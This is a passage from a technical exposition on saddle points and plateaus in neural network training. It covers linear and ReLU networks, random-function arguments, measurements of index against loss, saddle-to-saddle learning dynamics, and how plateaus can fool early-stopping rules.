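These rules are exact at any distance from the saddle, though r changes from step to step. If a run starts at (a, −a), p stays at 0 and only the difference changes. With η = 0.1, the difference shrinks to zero for every a up to about 4.3, so the run converges to the saddle. For example, a run from (1, −1) reaches (0.059, −0.059) after 23 steps.

From (1, −0.99) the sum starts at 0.01 and grows. The run comes closest to the saddle at step 23, at (0.120, 0.002). Between steps 14 and 33 the loss stays within 5% of ½, its value at the saddle. The loss falls below 0.01 at step 61, and the run ends near (1, 1).

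Ascent swaps the two multipliers, so the sum of the weights shrinks and their difference grows. From (a, a) with a between 0 and 1, the difference stays zero and the run ends at the saddle. At a = 1 the run stays at the minimum where it starts, and for larger a both weights grow without limit. From (0.5, 0.49), ascent approaches the saddle at first, but the difference of 0.01 grows until the weights have opposite signs, and the loss then rises forever.

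Under gradient flow, w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate, 2r·w₁w₂, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant. Each run therefore stays on one hyperbola, and only the lines w₂ = w₁ and w₂ = −w₁ pass through the origin. The run from (1, −0.99) has w₁² − w₂² = 0.0199, so the flow cannot come closer to the saddle than √0.0199 ≈ 0.141. Gradient descent came slightly closer, to 0.120, because each finite step shrinks w₁² − w₂² a little. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, use the matrix version of this conserved quantity to prove that gradient flow stays bounded in linear networks of any depth. Because the loss is a polynomial, and so analytic, Łojasiewicz's theorem then implies that every run converges to a critical point.

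With three weights in series, the Hessian at the origin is zero and the saddle becomes degenerate, which makes escape much slower.

### Linear networks with one hidden layer

A linear network has no activation functions, so it computes a linear function of its input, but its loss is still not convex in the weights. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) describes every critical point of the squared-error loss for such a network with one hidden layer. Every minimum is global and gives the same network function, and all other critical points are saddles.

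The easiest case to picture is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its inputs. The inputs vary along a set of perpendicular patterns, the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its pattern. At every critical point, the network passes on some of these patterns, at most one per hidden unit, and the loss is the total variance of the patterns it discards. At the minimum, the network keeps the patterns with the most variance. At a saddle, a hidden unit carries a pattern with less variance than it could, or none, and turning its weights towards a pattern with more variance lowers the loss.

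Take three inputs with variances 3, 2 and 1 and a single hidden unit, which gives six weights. The critical points fall into four classes. The curvatures in the table assume that the weights into and out of the unit have the same total size:

| Pattern that the hidden unit carries | Loss | Negative eigenvalues, out of 6 | Most negative curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| variance 3 | 3 | 0 | none |
| variance 2 | 4 | 1 | −1.1 |
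| variance 1 | 5 | 2 | −2.3 |
| none (all weights zero) | 6 | 3 | −6 |

The index rises with the loss even though the function is not random. Baldi remarked in a companion paper that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. In this example, the downward curvature at those saddles is also weaker.

The number of saddles grows quickly with network size. With 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten patterns, and all but one give saddles. Baldi and Hornik assume that the covariance matrix of the inputs is invertible and that the eigenvalues are positive and all different, conditions that hold for typical noisy data.

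They noted that gradient descent could get stuck at a saddle, but thought this unlikely in practice, because most programs update the weights after one or a few examples and so do not follow the exact gradient. That reasoning fails when all weights are zero, because the gradient of every example is zero there too. A random start is a better safeguard. Chitour and colleagues proved that, for almost every set of training data, gradient flow on a linear network with one hidden layer reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the result about minima to linear networks of any depth, but some saddles of the deeper networks have no negative curvature.

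### Interchangeable hidden units

For networks with activation functions, no complete list of critical points exists, but symmetry guarantees some. If two units in the same layer swap all their weights, the network computes the same function, so every minimum has many equivalent copies elsewhere in parameter space. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs paths between such copies along which two units gradually become identical and then trade places. The point where the units become identical is a critical point. In a small network and in a deeper one trained on handwritten digits, some of these points were saddles.

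Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that every critical point of a network with one hidden layer gives lines of critical points in a network with one more hidden unit. The smaller network computes the sum of aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) over its hidden units, where wⱼ is the vector of weights into unit j, aⱼ is the weight out of it, and σ is the activation function. If a unit with input weights w and output weight a is replaced by two units that both have input weights w, and whose output weights are γa and (1 − γ)a, the larger network computes the same function for any number γ.

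Replacing a hidden unit with two copies that have the same input weights, and splitting its output weight between them in proportions γ and 1 − γ, leaves the network's output unchanged. The derivative with respect to each copy's output weight is the same as for the original unit, and the derivatives with respect to the copies' input weights are γ and 1 − γ times the original ones. If the original network is at a critical point, all of these derivatives are zero, so every value of γ gives a critical point with the same loss.

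The curvature depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. If the input weights of one change by (1 − γ)δ and those of the other by −γδ, the changes in the output cancel to first order. To second order, the loss changes by

½γ(1 − γ)·δᵀBδ

where B is a symmetric matrix that depends on the network's remaining errors and on the second derivative of σ. It has one row per input, plus one if the units have a bias (a constant added to the weighted sum).

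If B has eigenvalues of both signs, some way of separating the copies lowers the loss, and every point on the line is a strict saddle, except possibly γ = 0 and γ = 1. If all of B's eigenvalues are positive, separating the copies raises the loss when γ is between 0 and 1. The points in that segment are then local minima, provided the smaller network was at a minimum, and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the segment consists of saddles and the rest of the line consists of local minima, under the same condition.

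Duplicating a unit therefore usually turns a minimum into saddles, but not always. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training ends on the exceptional segments in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*. They trained networks with one to five hidden units, two inputs and no biases. Depending on network size, 10% to 30% of runs converged to a point with duplicated units, where the loss equalled that of a smaller network. When they added biases, almost all of these segments disappeared. This fits the formula, because a bias adds a row to B, so one more eigenvalue has to share the sign of the others.

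The lines of saddles also affect the loss around them. Martinelli and colleagues moved a network slightly off such a line, at γ = 1.5, and followed gradient flow. A small displacement in one direction led to an ordinary minimum. The opposite displacement led into a channel parallel to the line, where the loss kept falling extremely slowly while the two output weights grew towards plus and minus infinity and the input weights became equal. Such a pair of units approximates a derivative of the activation function, as (σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε))/2ε does, and the approximation improves as the output weights grow. Training from ordinary random starts reached these channels with substantial probability on every dataset they tried. The weights in these runs never settle, although the runs look as if they had converged to a flat minimum. The runs' losses were about as low as those of ordinary minima.

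### Small ReLU networks

The loss of a ReLU network has kinks where its Hessian is undefined. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) therefore call a point stationary if no one-sided directional derivative of the loss is negative there. They classify the stationary points of networks with one hidden layer and squared error by whether they contain an "escape neuron".

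In a network with a single output, an escape neuron is a hidden unit whose output weight is zero but whose activity would match part of the remaining error if its input weights turned in some direction. Turning the input weights alone leaves the loss unchanged, and changing the output weight alone does not lower it. If both change, and the output weight changes by a small enough fraction of the change in the input weights, the loss falls in proportion to the product of the two changes. The loss falls in the same way when the weights of the two-weight network move away from the origin.

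Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. For networks with a single output, the converse also holds, and the loss falls quadratically in some direction from every stationary point that is not a local minimum. Such points resemble strict saddles even where the loss has kinks. With several outputs, a point with an escape neuron can still be a local minimum, though Wu and colleagues argue this is rare.

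The theorem allows local minima with large error. If every hidden ReLU unit is inactive on every training example, small changes to the weights leave the units inactive, and there is no escape neuron. The output stays at zero, so the network is at a flat local minimum however large its error.

For particular target functions, it is sometimes possible to list every critical point. *Gradient Descent Provably Escapes Saddle Points* uses such a list for ReLU networks with a single input that learn a straight line on an interval. At some of the saddle points, the network's output is a constant equal to the line's value at the midpoint of the interval.

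*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the critical points when one network with two ReLU units learns to imitate another. The inputs are normally distributed, the output weights are fixed at 1, and the target's weight vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. The paper proves that every critical point where both of the learner's weight vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum, where the two units match v₁ and v₂, or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature.

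The most important saddles lie on the line that bisects the angle between v₁ and v₂. Both learning units point along the bisector and together act as a single unit that approximates the sum of the two targets as well as one unit can. If the angle is 90 degrees, the lengths of their weight vectors add up to 1.51. Any split of that total gives a saddle, as with Fukumizu and Amari's duplicated units. The loss there is 0.089, compared with 0.659 when both weight vectors are zero, so a training run can make most of its progress before reaching the saddle. Earlier researchers have found local minima that are not global in networks with more units, so the result does not extend to ReLU networks in general.

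### The argument from high dimension

Products and symmetries show that saddles exist, but not that they are more of an obstacle than poor local minima. Dauphin and colleagues based that claim on an analogy with random functions, in three steps:

1. In a random Gaussian function of many variables, almost all critical points with high values are saddles, and almost all minima have values close to the lowest.
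2. The losses of neural networks resemble such functions in this respect.
3. A training run that stalls at a high loss is therefore probably near a saddle, not a minimum.

A random Gaussian function is one whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Bray and Dean (2007), in the statistical physics paper *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, calculated how the critical points of such functions are distributed by height and index. In high dimensions, nearly all of them lie close to a curve on which the index rises with the height. Below a lower height threshold almost all critical points are minima, and above an upper one all are maxima.

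The curve arises because height and curvature are linked. In a random function whose statistics are the same everywhere, unusually high places tend to be hilltops, which curve downward, and unusually low places tend to be valley floors, which curve upward. The Hessian at a critical point behaves like a random symmetric matrix plus a constant on the diagonal that depends on the height. The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix follow Wigner's semicircle law, a distribution shaped like half an ellipse and centred on zero. At average height the constant is zero, so half the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. At lower heights the constant is positive. If the semicircle extends from −2 to 2, a constant of 1 leaves about 20% of the eigenvalues negative, and a constant of 2 leaves none. At greater heights the constant is negative, and a constant of −1 makes about 80% of them negative.

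People often give a simpler version of this argument. If each of N eigenvalues is equally likely to be positive or negative, like a coin flip, the chance that all are positive is 2⁻ᴺ, so minima are exponentially rare. But the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent. They tend to keep apart from one another, and forcing them all to one side of zero squeezes them together. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the chance that both are positive is about 15%, not 25%. Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, found that for large N and real symmetric matrices the chance falls as

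exp(−0.2747·N²)

where the constant is (ln 3)/4. With N = 100, this is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³, whereas a hundred coin flips give about 10⁻³⁰.

The coin-flip model therefore greatly overstates the chance that a critical point at average height is a minimum. It is also wrong at low heights, where the shift makes all the eigenvalues positive and most critical points are minima. Critical points this low are rare, but their probability falls only exponentially in N, rather than in N². Most minima are therefore at low heights, and the ratio of saddles to minima grows exponentially with the dimension.

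Even among random functions, the relation between height and index varies. In one random function that physicists use to model disordered magnets, defined on a high-dimensional sphere, almost all critical points below a threshold are minima, but at the threshold every index is equally likely. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, find three regimes, depending on how fast the volume of the region being studied grows with the dimension. In one, the average number of critical points shrinks exponentially. In another, the number below a given height either grows or shrinks exponentially, switching at the same height for every index. A layered structure, in which the index also matters, appears only in the third.

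The second step of the argument is less secure, because a network's loss has structure that a random function lacks. The squared error of a network with a linear output layer is a convex quadratic function of the output weights, so the loss cannot curve downward along them. Wu and colleagues prove that the ReLU networks they study can have a local maximum only where the output is zero on every training example, whereas a random Gaussian function has as many maxima as minima on average. Symmetry also gives networks lines of critical points, while a typical random function has only isolated critical points.

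A network can also have exponentially many saddles without resembling a random function. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) analyses a single unit that searches for N hidden features in its N inputs, with its weight vector held at length 1. There are 2N optimal weight vectors and 2ᴺ at which the objective is worst. The remaining critical points are saddles, where some weights are zero and the others have equal size. Each weight can be positive, negative or zero, which gives about 3ᴺ saddles. The symmetry of the problem produces all of them, 12 for N = 3 and 58,004 for N = 10.

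The data matter as well. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) describes a rival view, that deep networks are easy to train because of properties of the data and not just because they have many parameters. It gives examples of datasets and architectures with bad local minima, which an argument about dimension alone cannot explain.

### Measuring index against loss

Dauphin and colleagues tested the analogy on networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They shrank images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) to 10 × 10 pixels. They ran 200 Newton searches on the digits. Half of these started from weights reached during the first 20 passes through the data in 20 training runs, with a little random noise added. For the photographs, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes and started the searches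 from weights saved during training.

On both datasets, the points lay along a curve on which the index rose with the training error. The eigenvalues shifted towards negative values at higher error, as the theory predicts. However, they did not follow the semicircle law, and a large share were close to zero, a sign that the error surface around the points is flat. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that the predictions hold qualitatively for neural networks.

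The conclusion depends on the searches having found critical points. Frye and colleagues checked this first on a linear autoencoder, for which Baldi and Hornik's result gives the true relation between index and loss. A version of Newton's method recovered that relation, but only if the search continued until the squared gradient norm was below 10⁻¹⁰. Points taken as soon as it fell below 10⁻² gave a very different relation. When they added a curved activation function to the network and kept the same data, the searches stopped with much larger gradients.

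The cause is zero curvature in some directions. Newton's method cannot divide by zero curvature, so it usually leaves out the components of the gradient in those directions. If the whole gradient lies in such directions, the step is zero and the search stops, even though the loss is still sloping. Frye and colleagues call these points gradient-flat. The point with a slope of 3.3 on their two-variable function is an example, since the curvature along the slope is zero there. Methods that minimise ½‖∇f‖² also stop at gradient-flat points, because their steps are proportional to H∇f, which is zero there.

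Frye and colleagues measured how common gradient-flat regions are by running 100 searches on a small autoencoder with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 digits shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 steps, 14% of the searches had reached a squared gradient norm below 10⁻⁸, their test for a critical point. Another 28% had stopped in gradient-flat regions, and the other 58% had reached neither. Of all the searches, 89% passed through at least one point where almost all of the gradient lay in directions without curvature.

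The points that failed the test still reproduced the earlier result. Their index rose with the loss, and none with a high loss had an index near zero. The few points that passed did not fit this pattern. Their index was low but not zero, and their loss was that of a network that outputs the average of the data for every image.

Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, so it is impossible to tell how many of their points were critical. Frye and colleagues could not reproduce the search exactly, and a damped Newton method like the one in the original experiment performed poorly for them. They also note that the saddle-free run on the large autoencoder seems to have ended with a gradient norm of about 1, only a tenth of its size during training.

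Both groups found the rising curve, so it still holds for points that training or a search passes through. The same shape appears along the path of gradient descent on a linear network, so it may hold for typical points on a network's loss surface. The curve is therefore consistent with the random-function theory but does not confirm its prediction about critical points. Frye and colleagues allow that there may be critical points with this relation that the searches failed to reach.

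Some neural networks do have high-loss minima. In another test, Frye and colleagues trained a classifier with 1,160 weights on 50 images of zeros and ones with shuffled labels. One search reached a point with no measurable negative curvature and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, the same as a classifier that gives both labels equal probability. The same network fitted nearly all the labels with other weights. Frye and colleagues also cite proofs that bad local minima exist for almost all architectures and datasets. Good initial weights may still keep training away from these minima. The searches don't settle that question, because they can find minima that gradient descent from an ordinary start would never approach.

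## Plateaus and training that moves from saddle to saddle

If all the weights of a network start close to zero, training starts close to a saddle. The point where every weight is zero is a critical point for any network with two or more layers, no biases and an activation that is zero at zero, because changing one layer has no effect while the others are zero. Training from such a start begins with a plateau, a stretch in which the loss hardly falls. The plateau's length depends mostly on how many layers start small. Some networks later pass through more plateaus, each near a different saddle.

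### Depth and the saddle at zero weights

The network with two weights in series has a strict saddle at zero, with curvatures 1 and −1. A third weight removes this curvature. With weights x, y and z, an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is

½(1 − xyz)² = ½ − xyz + ½(xyz)²

The lowest term after the constant has degree three, so the Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix and the critical point is degenerate. It is still a saddle, because a small positive product xyz lowers the loss and a small negative one raises it. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* gives the same expansion for linear networks with weight matrices. If inputs and targets are correlated, the lowest non-constant term at zero weights has a degree equal to the number of layers, so only the two-layer network has any curvature there.

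The missing curvature makes escape much slower. Suppose L weights in series all start at the same value w. Gradient flow keeps them equal, and w obeys

dw/dt = (1 − w^L)·w^(L−1)

Near zero the first factor is almost 1. The weights therefore grow at a rate proportional to w when L = 2, to w² when L = 3 and to w³ when L = 4. The table gives the time that gradient flow needs to bring the weights to 0.5:

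| Weights in series | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 | Share of the first time spent below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 17% |
| 3 | 98 | 998 | 51% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 75% |

Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds 2.3 units to the time for two weights, but multiplies it by ten for three weights and by a hundred for four. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps, so four weights that start at 0.01 need about half a million steps.

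These times assume that all the weights start equally small. The gradient of the three-weight loss is also zero wherever two of the weights are zero, so every point on the three coordinate axes is a critical point. At (c, 0, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues c, −c and 0. Every point on the axes except the origin is therefore a strict saddle, and its curvature shrinks to zero as the point approaches the origin. A run from (0.1, 0.01, 0.01) starts near one of these strict saddles, and the two smaller weights reach 0.5 after about 28 units of time, compared with 98 when all three start at 0.01.

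### How many layers start small

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, generalise this calculation to networks with activation functions and wide layers. In their setting the first r layers start with weights of a small scale ε, and the other layers start at ordinary size. The escape time then depends on ε as follows:

| Layers that start small | Escape time grows like | Point where those layers are exactly zero |
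|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | a constant | not a critical point |
| r = 2 | log(1/ε) | strict saddle |
| r ≥ 3 | ε^(−(r−2)) | degenerate saddle |

The total number of layers affects only the constant factor in the delay. In a network with ten layers, three of them small, the delay grows like 1/ε, as it does for three weights in series.

A chain of single weights shows where the law comes from. Let κ be the product of the weights that start at ordinary size, and let Γ be the correlation between input and target. While the r small weights are near zero, they all follow dw/dt ≈ κΓw^(r−1). For r = 3, the time they take to grow from ε to a threshold ϑ is (1/ε − 1/ϑ)/(κΓ). With ε = 0.01, ϑ = 0.5 and κ = Γ = 1, the time is 98, as listed in the table of times.

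In a real network the layers are matrices, and the calculation works only if they grow together. In linear and ReLU networks they do, because gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers exactly constant, as it does with w₁² − w₂² in the two-weight network. Rawal and DeWeese show that with other activations this difference changes at a rate governed by zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a hidden unit and σ is the activation. This expression is zero for ReLU. For tanh it is about −⅔z³ when z is small, so its magnitude is less than a millionth at z = 0.01. The layers therefore stay nearly balanced until the network has left the saddle, and the flow reduces to the growth of one signal.

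The proof covers gradient flow on the squared error for networks with one output and smooth activations that are zero at zero and have a positive slope there, such as tanh and GELU. It assumes that the inputs average to zero, that there is a bound on how heavy their tails are, and that Γ is positive. When there are many inputs, Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging the target times the input. If the target is x² and the inputs are symmetric around zero, Γ is zero and the law gives no prediction.

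The result also requires the starting network's output to correlate positively with the target, by an amount typical of its scale. Flipping the signs of the last layer's weights reverses the sign of this correlation, so if the starting distribution is symmetric, half of all random starts fail the condition. In the two-weight network, such a start has weights of opposite signs and must shrink towards the saddle before it can leave.

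Rawal and DeWeese tested the law by simulating gradient flow in networks with one to six small layers, using 12 random starts for each setting. For each r, they fitted the unknown constant at the smallest ε, and the escape times this predicted at the other scales agreed closely with the simulations. With three different smooth activations and r = 4, the fitted constant stayed within about 1% as long as ε was below 0.27 of the escape threshold. In tests on image inputs, a constant fitted to a single MNIST setting predicted the times for other targets, other scales and CIFAR-10. The predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and for small random batches.

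The escape time is also proportional to 1/Γ, and several features in the target can cancel one another in Γ. With uncorrelated inputs, two equally strong features that point the same way give twice the Γ of one feature alone. At an angle of 120 degrees they give only as much as one feature, so escape takes twice as long as when they are aligned. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two features towards cancellation, the escape time rose as Γ predicted. Across 18 settings, Γ predicted the escape time with an average error of 0.8%, while measures that ignored the angle were off by 38% or more.

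All the features in the target leave the saddle together, because a network with one output initially grows in only one direction. The theory does not cover later training, when the network learns the nonlinear part of the target and further delays could occur.

### Whether training can end at a degenerate saddle

The law gives the delay for starts that leave the saddle, but it doesn't exclude starts from which a run converges to it. The theorem of Lee and colleagues excludes them only for strict saddles, and x³ shows that its conclusion can fail for others. Whether training avoids a degenerate saddle depends on the higher derivatives there. A technique called blow-up helps reveal their effect by treating distance and direction from the saddle separately.

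The monkey saddle x³ − 3xy² shows how this works. In polar coordinates it is r³·cos 3φ, and gradient flow obeys

dr/dt = −3r²·cos 3φ and dφ/dt = 3r·sin 3φ

The factor r in the second equation changes only how fast the angle moves, so the angle follows a gradient flow on the circle for the function cos 3φ. It moves away from the three ridges, where the cosine is 1, and settles in one of the three valleys, where the cosine is −1. There r grows and the run escapes, so only runs that start exactly on a ridge converge to the saddle.

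*Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* turns this into a general test. The test takes the lowest-degree terms that remain after subtracting the loss at the saddle and restricts them to the unit sphere of directions, giving a function p. The paper calls a saddle weakly strict if every critical point of p with p ≥ 0 has a direction of negative curvature along the sphere. A typical run then turns away from every direction in which the loss rises or stays level. All strict saddles pass the test, and so does the monkey saddle. The function x³ fails because its sphere of directions is just two points, so the uphill one has no direction of negative curvature.

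The paper proves that, for a smooth loss, gradient flow converges to a weakly strict saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume, provided that the critical points of p are isolated. The result also covers sets of such saddles. If the loss is analytic and the set is connected, closed and bounded, almost no run even keeps returning closer and closer to it without settling.

The three-weight loss meets these conditions. Its lowest term is p = −xyz, which has 14 critical points on the sphere. Four are minima, where the loss falls, four are maxima, and the other six are saddles of p on the coordinate axes, where p = 0. At each of the ten points with p ≥ 0, p decreases in some direction along the sphere. The conserved differences between the squared weights confirm the conclusion, since they allow a run to reach the origin only if x, y and z have equal absolute values. Of these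 runs, only those with xyz < 0 converge to the origin, so its stable set is four half-lines in three-dimensional space.

For wider networks, it is still a conjecture that saddles that pass the test almost never attract gradient flow. The paper proves that in a linear network of any depth, the point where all weights are zero is weakly strict if inputs and targets are correlated. So are the saddles at which the number of all-zero matrices equals the degree of the lowest term, p. Each weight enters p at most to the first power, so the second derivatives of p with respect to single weights are all zero. On the sphere this makes the average curvature of p zero or negative wherever p ≥ 0, so some direction curves down unless all of them are flat. But if a hidden layer has two or more units, rotating that layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so the critical points of p form continuous families,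 while the theorem requires isolated ones. The paper conjectures that the conclusion holds without this requirement. Both the theorem and the conjecture concern gradient flow, not gradient descent with finite steps, and they don't cover the kinks of ReLU networks.

### Learning one singular value at a time

After leaving the saddle at zero, a run can arrive at another one. The best-understood case is a linear network with one hidden layer and several outputs, whose output is UVᵀx for two weight matrices U and V. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1), the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of UVᵀ and C, plus a constant, where C is the average of the target vector times the transposed input vector. Each singular value σ of C is the strength of one pattern linking a direction in the inputs to a direction in the outputs.

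If the two matrices start out balanced and aligned with these patterns, each pattern evolves independently. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, start from this known solution. The network's strength a for a given pattern obeys da/dt = 2(σ − a)a, and so

a(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/a(0) − 1)·e^(−2σt))

This S-shaped curve stays near zero at first, then rises quickly and levels off at σ. It reaches half of σ at time ln(σ/a(0) − 1)/(2σ), so a pattern four times as strong gets halfway to its final value in about a quarter of the time.

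Take two patterns with singular values 2 and ½, and let two hidden units handle one each. If all four weights start at 0.001, both strengths start at 10⁻⁶:

| Time | Strength for σ = 2 | Strength for σ = ½ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.125 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.000007 | 2.119 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.00005 | 0.192 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.0004 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.003 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.021 | 0.115 |
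| 13 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 0.035 |
| 18 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.000007 |

The loss curve has two plateaus, at 2.125 and 0.125, each corresponding to a saddle. With all four weights at zero, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2, −2, ½ and −½. When the first pattern is fitted and the weights for the second are zero, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, ½ and −½. The second saddle has one descent direction instead of two, and its strongest negative curvature is a quarter as large. The delays do not compound here as they do in the construction of Du and colleagues, because the second pattern grows the whole time the first is being fitted. By time 5, the second pattern's strength has increased about 150-fold.

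Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, prove that a random start leads to the same sequence. They start U at zero and V as a random matrix with perpendicular columns of length √(2ρ). As ρ tends to zero, the network at time s·log(1/ρ) has fully learned the singular values above 1/(2s) and none of the others, up to the number of hidden units. A pattern with singular value σ therefore appears at about time log(1/ρ)/(2σ). With ρ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 3.5 and 13.8 for the singular values 2 and ½, close to the exact half-way times of 3.6 and 13.1 in the example. They also prove that the resting points in between are strict saddles, and they credit earlier researchers with the basic mechanism.

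A run of this kind passes near very few of the saddles. A linear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units has trillions of them, but training from small weights passes near only ten, where the network fits just the strongest k patterns, for k from 0 to 9.

Martin and colleagues also separate the alignment of directions from the growth of strengths. The singular directions of UVᵀ first turn towards those of C, in a time that does not depend on ρ. Meanwhile, UVᵀ stays close to zero and the loss stays at its initial value, so the network makes progress during the first plateau without lowering the loss. The strengths grow only later, on the scale log(1/ρ). In simulations with 500 input dimensions, reducing ρ left the timing of the alignment unchanged and delayed the drop in the loss.

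Learning can happen in stages even when the loss curve has no steps. In simulations with 24 input dimensions and small ρ, the loss fell in visible steps, one per singular value. As the number of dimensions grows, the singular values crowd together and the steps merge. In the limit, the loss falls smoothly while a threshold moves continuously from the largest singular values to the smallest.

The separate stages also depend on small starting weights. If both strengths in the example start at 0.1 instead of 10⁻⁶, the half-way times are 0.7 and 1.4. The two rises overlap, and the loss falls about tenfold in each of the first two units of time, with no plateau. Very wide networks with larger starting weights can train in what is often called the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the network behaves almost like a linear function of them.

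More layers make the stages more distinct. With three layers, balanced and aligned weights that all start at 0.01 reach the halfway point for σ = 2 at a time of about 50 and for σ = ½ at about 198. The weights for the second pattern then linger near a degenerate saddle, since three of them have to grow together from almost zero. This calculation assumes alignment, and Martin and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously established whether alignment still comes before growth in deeper networks.

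### Random batches, ReLU and attention

In stochastic gradient descent, random batches affect when the network learns each pattern, but apparently not the order in which it learns them. Corlouer and colleagues model the method as a differential equation with a random term whose size depends on the current weights. For balanced and aligned deep linear networks, they derive a separate random equation for each pattern. The noise acting on a pattern peaks while the network is learning it. Once the pattern is learned, the noise fades to zero if the labels have no errors, but with noisy labels the pattern's strength keeps fluctuating around its final value.

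In experiments with a six-layer linear network and five patterns, stochastic gradient descent learned the patterns in the same order as gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. One would expect this slowdown near the Type-II saddles of Ziyin and colleagues, where noise slows the typical escape. The network did not start out balanced and aligned, so its agreement with the theory is only empirical.

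For deep ReLU networks, the proofs cover only the first escape. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the loss near zero weights, where it is a constant plus a function that is multiplied by c^L when all the weights are multiplied by c. As in the blow-up method, they separate the size of the weights from their direction. The direction settles first, and then the size grows explosively along it. The speed of each such escape direction measures how quickly the loss falls along it.

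They prove that along the fastest escape direction the deeper layers have nearly rank one, that is, one singular value dominates each weight matrix. In layer ℓ, the others make up at most about 8c/√ℓ of the sum of all the squared singular values, where c depends on the data. The bound is weak for networks of ordinary size because it falls below 100% only when ℓ exceeds 81c². If the fastest escape speed is half its largest conceivable value, this happens around layer 450.

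Early layers can have rank above one in the fastest escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues train a three-layer ReLU network on eight points on a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1. The highest escape speed is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 if every layer has rank one, but a network whose first layer has rank two reaches 0.5. In their experiments, gradient descent followed the faster direction more often in wider networks.

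Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits from small weights and saw two plateaus. After the first, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. Towards the end of training, a second dominant singular value appeared. The theorem explains at most the tendency in the first escape, since its bound is uninformative for six layers. They conjecture that later saddles follow, each with a higher rank. They also suspect that distinct plateaus in ReLU networks require depth as well as small weights, because the plateaus were less distinct with four layers than with six.

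Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study later saddles at which some hidden neurons have only zero incoming and outgoing weights, in networks with ReLU-type activations. They show that if gradient flow starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time. During that time the weights of those neurons remain small but settle into a fixed direction, as they do near the origin. In their experiments, gradient descent then leaves the saddle and approaches another of the same kind with more active neurons.

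Existing proofs cover the time training spends near the origin, its arrival at the next saddle, and its time near later saddles. Nobody has combined them into a proof for the full training path of a deep nonlinear network, which Kumar and Haupt call an open problem. They also turned the observed sequence of saddles into a training algorithm that starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network until it stops making progress, adds a neuron with specially chosen weights, and repeats.

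The evidence is less direct for attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a text. Rawal and DeWeese cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who explain staged learning in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks as movement between invariant sets. Rawal and DeWeese also cite studies that found abrupt stages in simplified attention models and near-stationary stretches when transformers learn to predict the next symbol from the preceding ones. Researchers have seen stepwise loss curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers when they varied the scale of the initial weights. A step in a loss curve does not by itself show that a saddle caused it. Confirming that would require measuring the gradient and curvature on the plateau. Large models are also seldom trained from weights as small as the theory requires.

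### What a plateau does to a stopping rule

Programs often end training when the loss has stopped improving. Suppose a rule stops training in the two-pattern example as soon as the loss has fallen by less than 1% over the last 200 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first 200 steps cover two units of time, during which the loss falls from 2.125 to 2.119, or 0.3%. The rule ends the run at step 200, before the network has learned either pattern.

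A window of 400 steps lets the run pass both plateaus, but no fixed window is safe for all starting scales and depths. If the weights start at 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.001, the first pattern appears only after about 700 steps, so the 400-step window fails too. With more layers, the required window grows much faster as the starting weights shrink. Three weights in series that start at 0.01 need about 9,800 steps to reach 0.5, and after the first 5,000 steps the loss has fallen by only about 0.001%.

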